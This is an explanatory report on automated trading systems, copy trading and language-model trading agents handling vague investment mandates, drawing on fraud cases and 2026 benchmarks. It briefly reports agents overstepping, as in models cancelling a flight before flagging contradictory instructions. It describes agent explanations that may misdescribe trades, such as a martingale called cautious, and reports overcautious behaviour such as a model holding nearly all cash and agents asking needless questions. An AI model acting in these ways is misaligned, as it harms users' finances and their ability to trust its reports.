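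A grid rule gets a similar result by adding to a losing position at fixed price steps. Suppose the program buys 10 shares at $100 and 10 more each time the price falls another $2, then sells everything once the price is a little above its average cost. If the price falls to $90, the program holds 60 shares at an average of $95. It makes a profit if the price recovers slightly more than half of its fall, which often happens. But if the price falls to $80, the program holds 110 shares that cost $9,900, almost all of a $10,000 account, and is down $1,100. Someone who had bought only the first 10 shares would be down $200. The loss does not appear among the program's completed trades until it sells, so a seller who advertises only completed trades can truthfully report that nearly all of them made money.

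### Fraud, missing licences and honest failure

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and retail currency trading in the United States, has brought several cases against sellers of automated trading systems. The cases involve different kinds of wrongdoing. Silver Star Live, for example, led to two of them.

From at least July 2018 to March 2019, Silver Star Live offered customers a currency "autotrader" under the slogan "Our Trades, Your Account". The CFTC (2019) found that the two companies behind it had acted as trading advisers without registering, which would have been a violation however well the autotrader performed. It ordered the companies and two officers to pay $75,000. Customers had to set up the software and load its updates themselves, but the CFTC still concluded that the companies exercised discretion over the accounts, because the algorithm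 entered and left trades without the customer's involvement. A company that packages a language model for trading could face the same argument.

The CFTC (2020) then sued the program's creator, David Mayer, for fraud. Mayer admitted in testimony that he had never traded the system in a live account, according to BehindMLM's *Silver Star Live’s David Mayer sued by CFTC for fraud*. The performance claims came from demo accounts, which simulate trades without real money. A court entered a default judgment of over $15.6 million against Mayer and the two companies, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Georgia Man and Two Companies to Pay* (2021). The $3.91 million it counted as client losses was what clients had paid for the software, according to BehindMLM's *$15.6 mill Silver Star Live judgment entered against David Mayer*. That is roughly $430 for each of the more than 9,000 clients,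 not including any trading losses.

Other cases involved similar sales pitches. The CFTC (2019) alleged that the sellers of another system charged members up to about $9,000 for access, advertised "Free Money", and failed to explain properly that some results were simulated. *May this serve as a warning to unsuspecting Forex*, in Finance Magnates, reports an NFA complaint about a webinar that presented a computerised currency system as almost risk-free and consistently profitable. A firm called ROFX claimed to have a trading robot and to guarantee customers against losses. Shome (2022), in *CFTC Charges ROFX and 5 Promoters for $58 Million FX Fraud*, put the sum involved in the CFTC's case against it at $58 million or more. The charges included misappropriation of funds, which would hurt customers however good the trading rule was.

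Finance Magnates' *CFTC Takes Action against Alleged $5 Million Forex Scheme* reports that the defendants lost more than $3 million in leveraged currency trading, then assured investors that AI trading algorithms could recover the money. The CFTC's *Fraud Advisory* on trading systems sold online warns that no system can guarantee profits, and that advice applies here too.

We can learn little from these cases about how often honest programs fail, because regulators can act against a seller who lied or had no licence but usually have no case if the seller disclosed the risks and the trading rule stopped working. The banks' 215 strategies are better evidence of failure rates, since there is no need to assume that the banks invented their backtests.

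With overfitting, the line between carelessness and deception is less clear. Bailey and colleagues liken hiding the number of failed tries to a fraudulent email scheme in which the customer also sees only the success. But they think most analysts who produce overfitted backtests sincerely believe in them. Perhaps the fairest view is that a seller who doesn't know better is careless, while one who knows how many tries it took and leaves that out is deceiving the customer.

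### Copy trading and its leaderboards

With copy trading, the customer relies on a person's judgement instead of a fixed rule. The customer picks a lead trader and sets aside money to follow them. When the lead trader puts 1% of their portfolio into an asset, the service puts 1% of that money into the same asset at the same moment. The customer can stop at any time, and the service then sells the copied positions at the current price.

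Most customers find a lead trader through a leaderboard that ranks traders by measures such as last month's return or the percentage of their trades that made money. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports data from four platforms showing that customers concentrate on very few traders. On eToro, about 1.25% of ranked traders had anyone copying them, and the top 5% of those accounted for 92.8% of all copying relationships.

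If 100 traders each ran the $10 martingale for 100 rounds, about 46 would have perfect records, and a customer who sorted a leaderboard like this by profitable days would find them at the top. Some platforms add a risk score based on factors such as leverage and how much the trader's assets fluctuate. That should help, but a score based on past fluctuations won't reflect the risk of a loss that hasn't happened yet.

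Lead traders' pay gives them reasons to trade in ways that don't suit their copiers. When Apesteguia and colleagues wrote their paper, ZuluTrade paid lead traders half a pip on the volume their copiers traded. A pip is normally 0.0001 in a currency's price, so for every €100,000 that copiers exchanged for dollars, the lead trader earned $5, whether the copiers made or lost money. This rewards frequent trading. eToro offered fixed payments and up to 2% a year of the money following the trader, which rewards attracting copiers. The quickest way to climb a ranking based on recent returns is to take a large risk that happens to pay off.

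### Who copies, and whom

It is hard to tell from platform data whether copying makes people take more risk, because risk-takers may be more likely to join. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 176 students at Heidelberg in 2017.

The students first chose among four lotteries, which showed how much risk they wanted. They then chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it. Each asset started at 100 and ran for up to 40 periods. Asset A stayed at 100, B moved up and down moderately, and C and D could also crash to 50 and stay there. D, by far the riskiest, had a 4% chance of crashing each period and otherwise rose 10% or fell 3%, so a student who held it to the end had about an 80% chance of a crash. Based on their lottery choices, only 3 of the 176 students should have wanted D.

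Everyone then chose again, under one of three treatments:

- In the baseline treatment, 80 students repeated the choice with no new information.
- In the information treatment, 48 students first saw a list of what the baseline students had chosen the first time and what they had earned, with the highest earners on top.
- In the copying treatment, 48 students saw the same list with a "Copy" button beside each name. A student who pressed it received whatever the copied person had earned in the second round, without knowing what that person had chosen.

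In the baseline treatment, 32.5% of students chose asset D the second time, compared with 47.9% of those shown the list. The list alone increased risk-taking, even though these students could have scrolled down to see who had crashed.

In the copying treatment, 17 of the 48 students (35%) copied someone. Fifteen of the 17 copied a person who had picked asset D, the riskiest, in the first round, and 12 copied the top earner. Together with the students who picked D themselves, these copiers brought the share of the group in D to 65%. Based on the lotteries, only one of the 48 had been expected to choose it. In the copying treatment, 29% of students looked no further than the top five earners, compared with 4% of those who had the list but no copy button.

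The more risk-averse students were more likely to copy. This suggests that cautious people delegate to avoid a difficult choice and end up with more risk than they would have chosen. But just 17 students copied, and the effect is only weakly significant once the analysis includes other characteristics such as gender and field of study.

The copying group had the highest average earnings of the three because the top earner, whom most of them followed, unexpectedly switched to the moderate asset B in the second round and did fairly well. Apesteguia and colleagues reply that a lucky outcome doesn't make a bad decision good, which seems right. The followers also didn't know that the lead trader had changed strategy, and this time the change happened to help them. The 2018 paper concluded that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking and lowers welfare as judged before the outcome is known.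 The abstract of the version published in 2020 keeps only the conclusion about risk.

Students playing for an average of under €12 may not behave like investors with savings at stake. Apesteguia and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger on real platforms, where people join intending to copy and find it harder to see how much risk a trader took. An experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission had a broadly similar result. Participants who could copy a "high performing" user made 18% more trades than a control group.

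The field studies of trading platforms that Apesteguia and colleagues summarise are more mixed, and some favour copying. Pan, Altshuler and Pentland (2012) found that the most followed traders on eToro were often, though not always, the most successful. Liu and colleagues (2014) found that copied trades were more likely to make money than ordinary trades, but winning copied trades earned less than ordinary winning trades, and losing ones typically lost more. Grid and martingale strategies also produce frequent small gains and larger losses, although the cause here may be simpler. Pelster and Hoffmann (2018) found that traders with copiers are more prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling winners quickly and holding on to losers.

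### What the regulators found

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, surveyed its members about copy trading and published the results in *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (May 2025). Members said that copying can be cheaper than an adviser and can give inexperienced people access to strategies they could not run themselves. They listed more harms, including copied trades that don't fit the customer's finances or tolerance for risk, fees from frequent trading, poorly qualified lead traders, and unannounced changes of strategy. When a lead trader has many followers, their orders can also move the price, so followers pay more than the person they are copying.

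Regulators have brought few cases about copy trading, and IOSCO reports that these often turned out to be cross-border frauds by unlicensed firms. The French regulator had received 22 complaints since the start of 2021 that proved to involve scams. Quebec's regulator warned about three schemes that sold robot trading signals through multi-level marketing. In August 2023, Australia's regulator, ASIC, took an investment platform to court. ASIC alleged that the platform had failed to meet its duty to consider which customers its product suited when it offered copy trading in contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price changes. This allegation did not depend on any lead trader being dishonest.

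The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidance in 2023 on how national regulators in the EU should supervise firms that offer copy trading. It covers the information customers get, whether the service suits them, how firms pay lead traders, and what qualifications lead traders need.

IOSCO proposed five good practices for firms that offer copy trading:

1. Check whether the service counts as investment advice, portfolio management or another activity that needs a licence.
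2. Monitor how the firm and its lead traders advertise the service, including what they disclose about lead traders' pay.
3. Have procedures for selecting and removing lead traders that consider their qualifications, knowledge and competence, and any complaints.
4. Regularly review how lead traders behave and how their copiers fare.
5. Assess conflicts of interest, especially those that come from paying lead traders.

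The five practices are sensible but non-binding guidance. None directly covers matching a customer with a suitable lead trader, and a firm has that duty only if it comes with the licence in the first practice. A firm might follow all five and still not help the customer in Heidelberg who wanted little risk and copied the holder of asset D.

### Which failures carry over to language models

Overfitting is almost the same problem for a language-model agent, because the wording of the instruction is a parameter, much like the 10 and 50 days in the moving-average rule. A user who tries ten prompts on last year's prices and keeps the best could see a Sharpe ratio of around 1.57 from luck. Robinhood customers who run several agents against each other and give the winner more money have the same problem. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model trained on last year's news may also have memorized which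 shares went up, so a backtest over that year partly measures its recall.

Leaderboards could come back if users share their agents or prompts and a website ranks them by recent returns. The luckiest and riskiest would then be at the top again. IOSCO notes that some brokers already offer algorithms, including AI-based ones, as lead traders. Crowding could also come back, even without a leaderboard, if many customers give similar instructions to the same model and it buys shares in the same small company for all of them.

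Doubling after losses is harder to judge. An expert advisor does it only if a programmer wrote the rule, and anyone with the source code can find that rule. A language model could start doubling without one, by reasoning that a bigger position would recover the loss sooner. But it can also do the arithmetic in the table above, and could warn a user who asks for a martingale that seven losses in a row would cost $1,270.

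The mismatch between the user and the strategy is the failure that a language model need not repeat. An expert advisor cannot read a mandate, and a lead trader has usually never heard from the people copying the trades. A language model that knows the user needs the money for rent can rule out something like asset D. If the user's circumstances change, it can change the strategy without waiting for someone to adjust a parameter. But it might still give too much weight to "grow" in the mandate and too little to the rest of the sentence, which would leave the user no better off than with a badly chosen expert advisor.

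Unlike a fixed program, a language model can also explain its reasoning, so the user can correct a misreading before the first trade. But the explanation is less dependable than an expert advisor's source code because it may leave out what actually led to a trade. The user should compare it with the orders. An agent that doubles its stake after each loss, from $10 to $20, $40 and $80, is running a martingale, even if it describes its approach as cautious.

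## Acting on a vague mandate

How an agent should act on an instruction such as "grow it without losing too much" depends partly on what is wrong with the instruction.

### Vague, ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory instructions

An instruction is vague when it has clear cases but no sharp boundary between them. Almost nobody would call a $50 loss on $10,000 "too much", and almost everybody would call a $9,000 loss too much, but nothing in the words fixes a point in between. Other instructions fail in different ways:

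- An ambiguous instruction has two or more distinct meanings. "Buy 100 of Ford" could mean 100 shares or $100 worth of shares. At $12 a share, the two orders differ by $1,100.
- An instruction with missing information leaves out something the agent needs. "Invest this for my house deposit" gives no date for buying the house.
- A conflict arises when the agent cannot follow two instructions at once. With $10,000, it cannot keep half the money in cash and also put $7,000 in an index fund.

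The agent can resolve the ambiguity about Ford by asking a question with two options. It may find the missing date in an earlier message, or it can ask for it. When instructions conflict, the user has to give something up, unless a rule already determines which instruction takes precedence. Vagueness is harder to resolve by asking, because the user may not have an exact figure in mind. If the agent asks "What do you mean by too much?", the user may well answer "Nothing crazy". The agent will usually do better to propose a figure and let the user correct it.

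Context can make a vague request clear. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified only if the request and its context together don't determine what the user wants done. "Buy 100 of Ford" could mean 100 shares or $100, but if the user has placed ten earlier orders in dollars, it is clear enough that they mean $100.

Models often miss these faults. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, and refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the versions where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. They got both versions right in about 51% of pairs where the change removed a needed detail, 39% where it made the action ambiguous, and 33% where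 it introduced a conflict. The benchmark has no separate category for vague words, and newer models may do better.

Seven of the models cancelled a user's flight before reporting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A trading agent could similarly sell a fund to pay for a purchase before noticing that the user had ruled the purchase out.

### What the agent needs to know before the first order

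A mandate has to settle six things before the agent trades:

- the purpose of the money, which determines what counts as success;
- the horizon, meaning when the user expects to spend it;
- the loss the user can afford, which is the most they could lose and still pay for what they need;
- the loss the user can tolerate, which is the most they would accept before wanting to stop;
- the permitted products, such as whether the agent may buy options or crypto;
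- the need for cash, meaning how much the user may withdraw before the horizon.

The affordable loss depends on the user's finances and the tolerable loss on their attitude to risk, so the two can differ widely. Someone with $400,000 in savings could lose the whole $10,000 without missing a bill and still be miserable about losing $1,000. A student who owes $9,000 in tuition next month can afford to lose only $1,000 but may happily accept a $5,000 loss. The agent should plan around the lower figure in both cases, because a student who loses more than they can afford can't pay the tuition, and a saver who loses more than they can tolerate may sell everything at a bad moment.

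When language models build portfolios, they tend to rely on the client's stated risk tolerance and neglect the client's finances. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, then worked out which facts about the clients best predicted the portfolios. For most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income carried very little. For GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, the weight was spread more evenly.

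Stated risk tolerance is also unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked American households the same question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. About 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 of these households and changed only that answer. Where a household's answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, or $2,400 to $3,500 of a $10,000 account. Some of those people had surely changed their minds, since the 2008 crash fell between the interviews. But in a separate group who answered twice within six months, with no crash in between, the second answer still moved the advice by 11 to 18 points on average.

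### Guess, read cautiously, ask or decline

When a mandate is unclear, the agent can guess the most likely meaning. This is quick, and a good human assistant would do the same for small choices. Most users would not want to be asked which of two nearly identical index funds to buy.

For larger choices, the guess depends too much on the model. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models from 2024 answer a broker's investor questionnaire 100 times each, as an unspecified individual investor. GPT-4o came out as moderately aggressive, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 as moderate. Current models may have other leanings, but a user's savings shouldn't depend on which model they connected. Choosing the likeliest meaning also ignores how bad a mistake would be. If six in ten users mean a $2,000 loss by "too much" and four in ten mean $500, an agent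 that always assumes $2,000 exposes the second group to four times the loss they had in mind.

An agent can avoid that mistake by taking the most cautious reading, because it can buy more tomorrow if it buys too little today, but it cannot undo a loss. However, the most cautious reading of "without losing too much" is to buy nothing, which ignores the instruction to grow the money. The agent therefore needs a cautious reading that satisfies the whole sentence. Even that reading takes too little risk for a user who wanted risk and could afford it.

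Good evidence supports asking the client. In a second experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, each model saw a client's earlier answer about risk and a new answer one level away from it. When the models gave advice without asking about the difference, the new answer moved the recommended share in stocks by 33.5 points on average. When the client was first asked about the difference and said the new answer was a mistake, the recommended share moved by only 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the models responded slightly more strongly than they had without asking. This is a best case, because the researchers wrote the question for the models and scripted perfectly clear replies.

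Agents often fail to ask for missing details. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the questions to three agents that search the web and write reports. Most often the agents did not notice that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, these answers lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing, probably because agents notice only the worst gaps. The result therefore does not show that stating an assumption is harmful, but it suggests that doing so in a finished report is a poor substitute for asking the user.

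Other agents ask too much or ask badly. In *LHAW* (2026), a test on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They therefore train a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

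*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as agents asked more questions, their performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined, while the burden on users grew. A sensible rule, close to the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), is to ask only when the answer is likely to change what the agent does. Under this rule, whether the user will need the money in six months is clearly worth asking.

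The agent can also decline to trade, which is right when no permitted trade fits the instruction, or when the user has to resolve a conflict and cannot be reached. But the user connected an agent to get something done, and one that declines whenever a phrase is vague would almost never trade. Liu and colleagues scored their models on pairs of tasks so that a model that always refused would score zero.

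For the $10,000 account, the agent should ask the few questions whose answers would change the portfolio and leave the money in cash until the user answers. It should guess on minor points and tell the user what it guessed.

### How OpenPM turns words into limits

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, built a test that converts a mandate into numbers and then enforces them. An agent manages a simulated $1 million in shares of large US companies, without borrowing or short selling. The user's word for risk sets the limits:

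| Mandate | Most in one holding | Most holdings | Least cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | none |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | none listed |

If the user writes a looser description, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model translates it into the same kinds of limit and reports a confidence level. Software then narrows the market to at most 50 shares that are easy to trade. Six language-model analysts score each share on evidence such as price movements, news and company filings, and another model, the constructor, proposes how much of each to hold. A fixed program called the critic cuts the proposal down to fit the limits, so they hold whatever the constructor proposes. A simulator then fills the orders at quoted prices.

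The constructors mostly kept to the numbers anyway. Across 90 portfolios under the balanced mandate, no proposal put more than 10% in one share or held more than 20 shares, though 24 reached the 10% limit. The models could not see a separate limit on thinly traded shares, and the critic had to reduce holdings in 37 portfolios to meet it. Cai and colleagues warn that models may comply less well with tighter mandates, but the result suggests that a number is much easier for a model to follow, and for anyone else to check, than a word like "cautious".

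However, the limits do not reflect what our user asked for. They stop the agent from betting everything on a few companies, but they do little to protect against a fall in the whole market. If all shares fell 30%, a $10,000 conservative portfolio with 10% in cash would lose $2,700, and a fully invested balanced one would lose $3,000. Neither portfolio would suit a user who thinks losing $1,500 is too much.

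When the translating model has low confidence, or the mandate contradicts itself, OpenPM flags the problem and applies the balanced limits. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where there is no user to ask, no real money is at stake, and every model must be compared on the same terms. It would be a poor rule for a real account. An unclear message isn't evidence that the user wants medium risk, and the balanced limits allow the agent to put everything in shares, so a retiree could end up with no cash because the model was unsure what "a cautious retiree" meant.

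Bakshi and colleagues found a similar shift towards the middle. When they told the models that people's answers about risk are unreliable, the models raised the average stock allocation they recommended to clients who had refused any financial risk from 4% to 22%. Some of those clients may have answered carelessly, but the others had said exactly what they wanted. OpenPM is right to flag an unclear mandate. In a live account, the agent should then ask the user to clarify it and keep the money in cash until they answer.

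An agent can also be too cautious. Cai and colleagues dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash from their results because it held almost everything in cash on every input, even when the evidence was strongly favourable.

### From one sentence to a written mandate

Suppose the user deposits the $10,000 and writes only "grow it without losing too much". The agent first checks what it already knows, including earlier messages and the user's other accounts at the broker. It finds nothing that helps, so it asks four questions, one at a time:

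1. What is this money for?
2. Might you need any of it sooner?
3. How much of it could you lose and still do what you are saving for?
4. At what account value would you want me to stop and check with you?

The user is saving for a car in about three years and may need $1,000 before then to repair the old one. They could lose $3,000 and settle for a cheaper car, but would want to stop at $8,500. The first answer includes a date. If it hadn't, the agent would have used its second question to ask for one, and set aside some cash without asking.

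The questions about loss are in dollars because "medium risk" would only replace one vague phrase with another. They also cover how much the user can afford to lose, which standard forms can miss. The broker's questionnaire that Cho and colleagues used has two questions about time and five about knowledge, experience and attitude to risk, but none directly about affordable losses.

The agent can now work out a portfolio. It plans around the tolerable loss of $1,500 because that is lower than the affordable loss of $3,000. If it assumes that shares could fall 35%, it can put about $4,200 in a broad stock fund, because 35% of $4,200 is $1,470. It keeps $1,000 in cash and puts the other $4,800 in short-term government bonds, which usually fluctuate much less. Because the agent recorded both limits, it can see that if shares fell by half, the user would lose $2,100, which is more than they wanted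 to lose but still within what they can afford.

Before placing an order, it sends the user a written mandate:

| Item | Mandate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and horizon | A car, in about three years | User's answer |
| Need for cash | Keep $1,000 available for repairs | User's answer |
| Affordable loss | $3,000 | User's answer |
| Tolerable loss | $1,500; stop and check at $8,500 | User's answer |
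| Permitted products | Broad stock funds and short-term government bonds; no options, crypto, short sales or borrowing | Agent's assumption |
| First purchases | $4,200 in a stock fund, $4,800 in bonds | Agent's proposal |
| Review | Every six months, or when the user's job, income or plans change | Agent's proposal |

The last column shows the user where to look for mistakes. A user who wanted some crypto can say so in one message, before the agent has bought anything. People often find out what they meant only when they see a result. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which researchers rewrote a question after reading an agent's answer, and in 176 of them the final version contained information missing from the first. A draft mandate gives the user something to react to at no cost.

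The research supports asking a few useful questions, but the choice of four is a judgement. If the user's first message already answers them all, the agent should ask none.

### Whether to trade little by default

The written mandate still doesn't specify how often the agent should trade. The best-known evidence is from a study of 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) found that the households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the market returned 17.9%. Over six years, $10,000 would grow to about $19,100 at the most active households' rate and $26,900 at the market's.

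Trading costs explain most of the gap. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha quote the finding that frequent and infrequent traders earned nearly the same before costs, but that infrequent traders earned 18.5% a year after costs. They question Barber and Odean's view that overconfidence led people to trade so much. For an agent, the reason people traded so much matters less than what it cost them. These costs have changed since the 1990s, when each trade carried a commission. Many brokers now charge no commission on shares, so the penalty for frequent trading is probably smaller, although traders still lose the difference between the buying and selling price.

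Costs remain serious in riskier products. In August 2026, India's securities regulator published Patankar and Rath's *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a study of futures and options traders. Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that about 87.7% of individual traders lost money in the latest financial year, and that around 90% of those who kept trading after two straight years of losses lost again. Outlook Money adds that roughly 440,000 people made a profit before costs but a loss after them. These figures are a good reason to leave options out of a mandate unless the user asks for them, but we can learn little from them about someone who holds a stock fund.

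The evidence that fund investors lose money through poor timing is weaker than it first looks. Morningstar's *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) estimates that the average dollar in US funds earned 8.7% a year over ten years, while the funds themselves returned 9.9%, and attributes the difference to when investors bought and sold. But Ptak notes that even regular saving from a pay cheque can create such a gap. *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns* (Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the previous year's edition, which had also found a gap of 1.2 percentage points, and concluded that poor timing cost investors only 0.10% a year.

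OpenPM tests language models more directly. In one experiment, five models could adjust their portfolios on each of the 44 trading days from the start of March to 1 May 2026. Each model's trades totalled between 22 and 44 times the value of its account. The two that traded most, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max, earned 6.8% and 7.4% before trading costs, more than the 5.8% from holding an index fund. After costs they earned less than the fund, at 5.1% and 4.8%. Trading less did not guarantee a better return, since GPT-5 traded least and earned only 4.2%, while Claude Opus 4.7 traded almost as little and earned 13.7%. Each model ran only once, over two months, so luck could explain much of the ranking, but not the reduction in returns from trading costs.

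One objection is that doing nothing also costs money. US stock funds returned 13.3% a year over the decade Ptak studied, enough to turn $10,000 into about $34,900. An agent that left the money in cash for fear of trading too much would have failed the user badly.

This is a good argument against holding cash for years, but not against trading little. Someone who bought a stock fund at the start and held it got the full return with one trade. So the agent should make the few purchases the mandate calls for and then leave them alone, unless the user's circumstances change or the holdings drift well away from the plan. The reason for each further trade should justify its cost.

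The objection is also a weak reason not to wait for an answer. At 13.3% a year, keeping the whole $10,000 in cash for a week costs about $26 on average, a small price for learning whether the user can afford to lose $3,000 or nothing. If the user doesn't reply for months, the cost becomes significant, so the agent should remind them and, if they have allowed it, move the cash somewhere that pays interest.

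### Three difficult instructions

"Double my money by Friday" gives a clear target and date, but meeting it requires a lot of risk. Suppose the agent has no trades that make money on average, which is a fair assumption over a few days. Then its chance of turning $10,000 into $20,000 is at most 50%, because even a 60% chance would be worth at least $12,000 on average, more than the user started with. To get near 50%, the agent would have to accept losing almost everything the rest of the time, and trading costs would lower the odds further.

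The agent should explain this and decline to pursue the target with the whole account. It could ask whether there is a smaller sum the user would be content to lose entirely. If the user says $200 and allows the agent to trade options with it, the agent has a clear mandate to gamble $200, and the old mandate still covers the other $9,800. OpenPM's default would serve this user poorly. If it treated the request as contradictory, it would buy a balanced portfolio of shares, which the user never asked for and which has almost no chance of doubling by Friday.

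A user who says "Do what you think best" gives the agent wide freedom over methods, but hasn't said what the money is for or how much they can lose. The agent should ask the same four questions rather than fill these gaps with the model's default level of risk. If the user replies "just get on with it", the agent should treat that as an instruction and stop asking, since more questions would only annoy them. It could then put perhaps a quarter of the money in a broad stock fund and the rest in short-term government bonds, and explain which answers would lead it to take more risk. If shares fell by half, the user would lose about $1,250. Some users could take much more risk, and they can say so at any time.

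In the last case, the mandate was clear when the user wrote it, but the user's circumstances have since changed. Six months after agreeing to the plan for the car, the user asks the same agent for help with a job application and mentions being laid off. The loss the user can afford may have dropped from $3,000 to nothing, and the $1,000 in cash may be needed for rent. The user may feel as relaxed about risk as before, so an agent that relied on stated risk tolerance would have no reason to change the plan.

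The agent should stop buying shares and ask whether the user now needs the money for living costs. It should not sell everything because of one remark, since the user may have a large severance payment or be about to start a new job. If the user does need the money, the agent should draft a new mandate with a shorter horizon and more cash. The written mandate asks the user to report a change of job because the agent cannot respond to a layoff it doesn't know about.

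## Loss limits and what happens when they are reached

Under the car buyer's written mandate, the agent stops and checks with the user when the account falls to $8,500. That limit is easy to follow because it is an account value in dollars. Many users would instead write something like "don't lose more than 10%", and the agent would have to work out what the 10% is measured against.

### Four ways to measure a loss

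Suppose a user deposits $10,000 and the account climbs to $12,000. The agent then buys 60 shares at $50, and they fall to $40. The account closed yesterday at $11,000 and is worth $10,500 now.

In the table, D is the deposit, W the account's current value, M its highest value so far and C its value at yesterday's close. For a single trade, q is the number of shares, P the price paid, p the current price and A the account's value when the agent bought the shares.

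| Limit | Loss as a share | Loss now | Where a 10% limit stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per trade | q(P − p) / A | 5% | Share price of $30 |
| Per day | (C − W) / C | 4.5% | Account value of $9,900 |
| From the deposit | (D − W) / D | None (up 5%) | Account value of $9,000 |
| Drawdown | (M − W) / M | 12.5% | Account value of $10,800 |

The account is up 5% on the deposit and down 12.5% from its peak. An agent that measures losses from the deposit can lose another $1,500 before it reaches the limit, while one that measures them from the peak should have stopped when the account was worth $300 more.

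*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on the outcomes of events. One account, run by a version of Grok, reached $11,554 in early February and ended at $7,999 in March. It lost 20.0% of the deposit, but its largest drawdown, or fall from a peak, was 30.9%. A 10% drawdown limit would have stopped it at about $10,400, still above the deposit. A 10% limit measured from the deposit would have let it fall to $9,000.

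The agent can ask the user whether to stop at $9,000 or whenever the account falls 10% below its highest value. If it can't ask, it should use the second limit, the drawdown. The highest value is never below the deposit, so a drawdown limit always stops the agent at least as early as the same percentage measured from the deposit. A user who finds this too strict can say so.

Neither a daily limit nor a per-trade limit caps an account's total loss. An account that loses 4.9% on each of five days never reaches a 5% daily limit but ends 22% down. In Prediction Arena, software kept each model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market, and all six models still lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. The safeguards that Zhang and colleagues list don't include a limit on total loss.

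Withdrawals can also distort a limit. If the car buyer takes out $1,000 for a repair, the account drops to $9,000 without any trading loss, leaving it only $500 above the $8,500 line. The agent should lower the line to $7,500 so that the user can still lose $1,500. It should also raise the line by the amount of any deposit, or the deposit would hide earlier losses.

The agent should value open positions at the price it could sell them for now. Zhang and colleagues do this, so a contract that a model buys at 50 cents and could sell for only 48 counts as a 2-cent loss. Counting only completed trades would hide losses on open positions, as it does for a grid program.

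### What a loss takes to recover

After losing a fraction L of its value, an account holds 1 − L of what it had. To recover, it needs a gain g such that (1 − L)(1 + g) = 1, which gives g = L / (1 − L).

| Loss | Gain needed to recover | Time at a steady 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.6 years |
| 15% | 18% | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 25% | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 100% | 10.2 years |

The gain needed to recover from a loss grows faster than the loss because the account has less money left to earn it with. For the car buyer, who wants the money in three years, a 15% loss early on might recover in time, but a 20% loss probably would not. The buyer's portfolio is also more than half bonds and cash, so a return of 7% a year is optimistic. A loss limit should therefore reflect when the user needs the money as well as their tolerance for losses.

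### Why a stop order is not a guarantee

An agent can try to enforce a loss limit on a single position with a stop order, which is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, called the stop price. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on these orders explains that the stop order then becomes a market order, which sells at whatever price is available, possibly below the stop price.

Suppose the agent buys 100 shares at $50 and sets a stop at $45 to limit the loss to $500. Bad news comes out overnight and the stock opens at $36. The stop order sells at about $36, and the user loses about $1,400. A stop-limit order, which also sets a lowest acceptable price, such as $44, would not sell at $36, so the user would still own the falling shares. A trailing stop, whose stop price rises with the share price, works like a drawdown limit for one position, but it can also sell far below its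 stop price after an overnight drop.

The Swiss franc's jump in January 2015 is a severe example. Switzerland's central bank had kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs for more than three years. Betting against the franc had become popular and seemed safe, according to Fortune (2015). On 15 January the bank abandoned the floor without warning, and the franc rose by as much as 41% against the euro, according to Swissinfo.

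Suppose a customer with 10,000 francs uses leverage of 20 to 1 to buy 200,000 francs' worth of euros at 1.20 francs per euro. If a stop order sells the euros at 1.18, the customer loses 3,333 francs. But if the first available price is 1.00, the same order sells there and the customer loses 33,333 francs, which empties the account and leaves the customer owing the broker 23,333 francs.

Many retail customers ended up in this position. Clients of FXCM, the largest US online broker for retail currency trading, owed it about $225 million, and Fortune put Interactive Brokers' exposure at $120 million. The British broker Alpari UK became insolvent. A teacher earning £18,000 a year lost £280,000 at the broker IG, according to *How could a teacher on £18,000pa lose £280,000 spread betting?* Some of IG's clients had set stops, but the market had almost disappeared by the time the orders triggered.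 IG sold guaranteed stops in some markets, but not for the euro against the franc.

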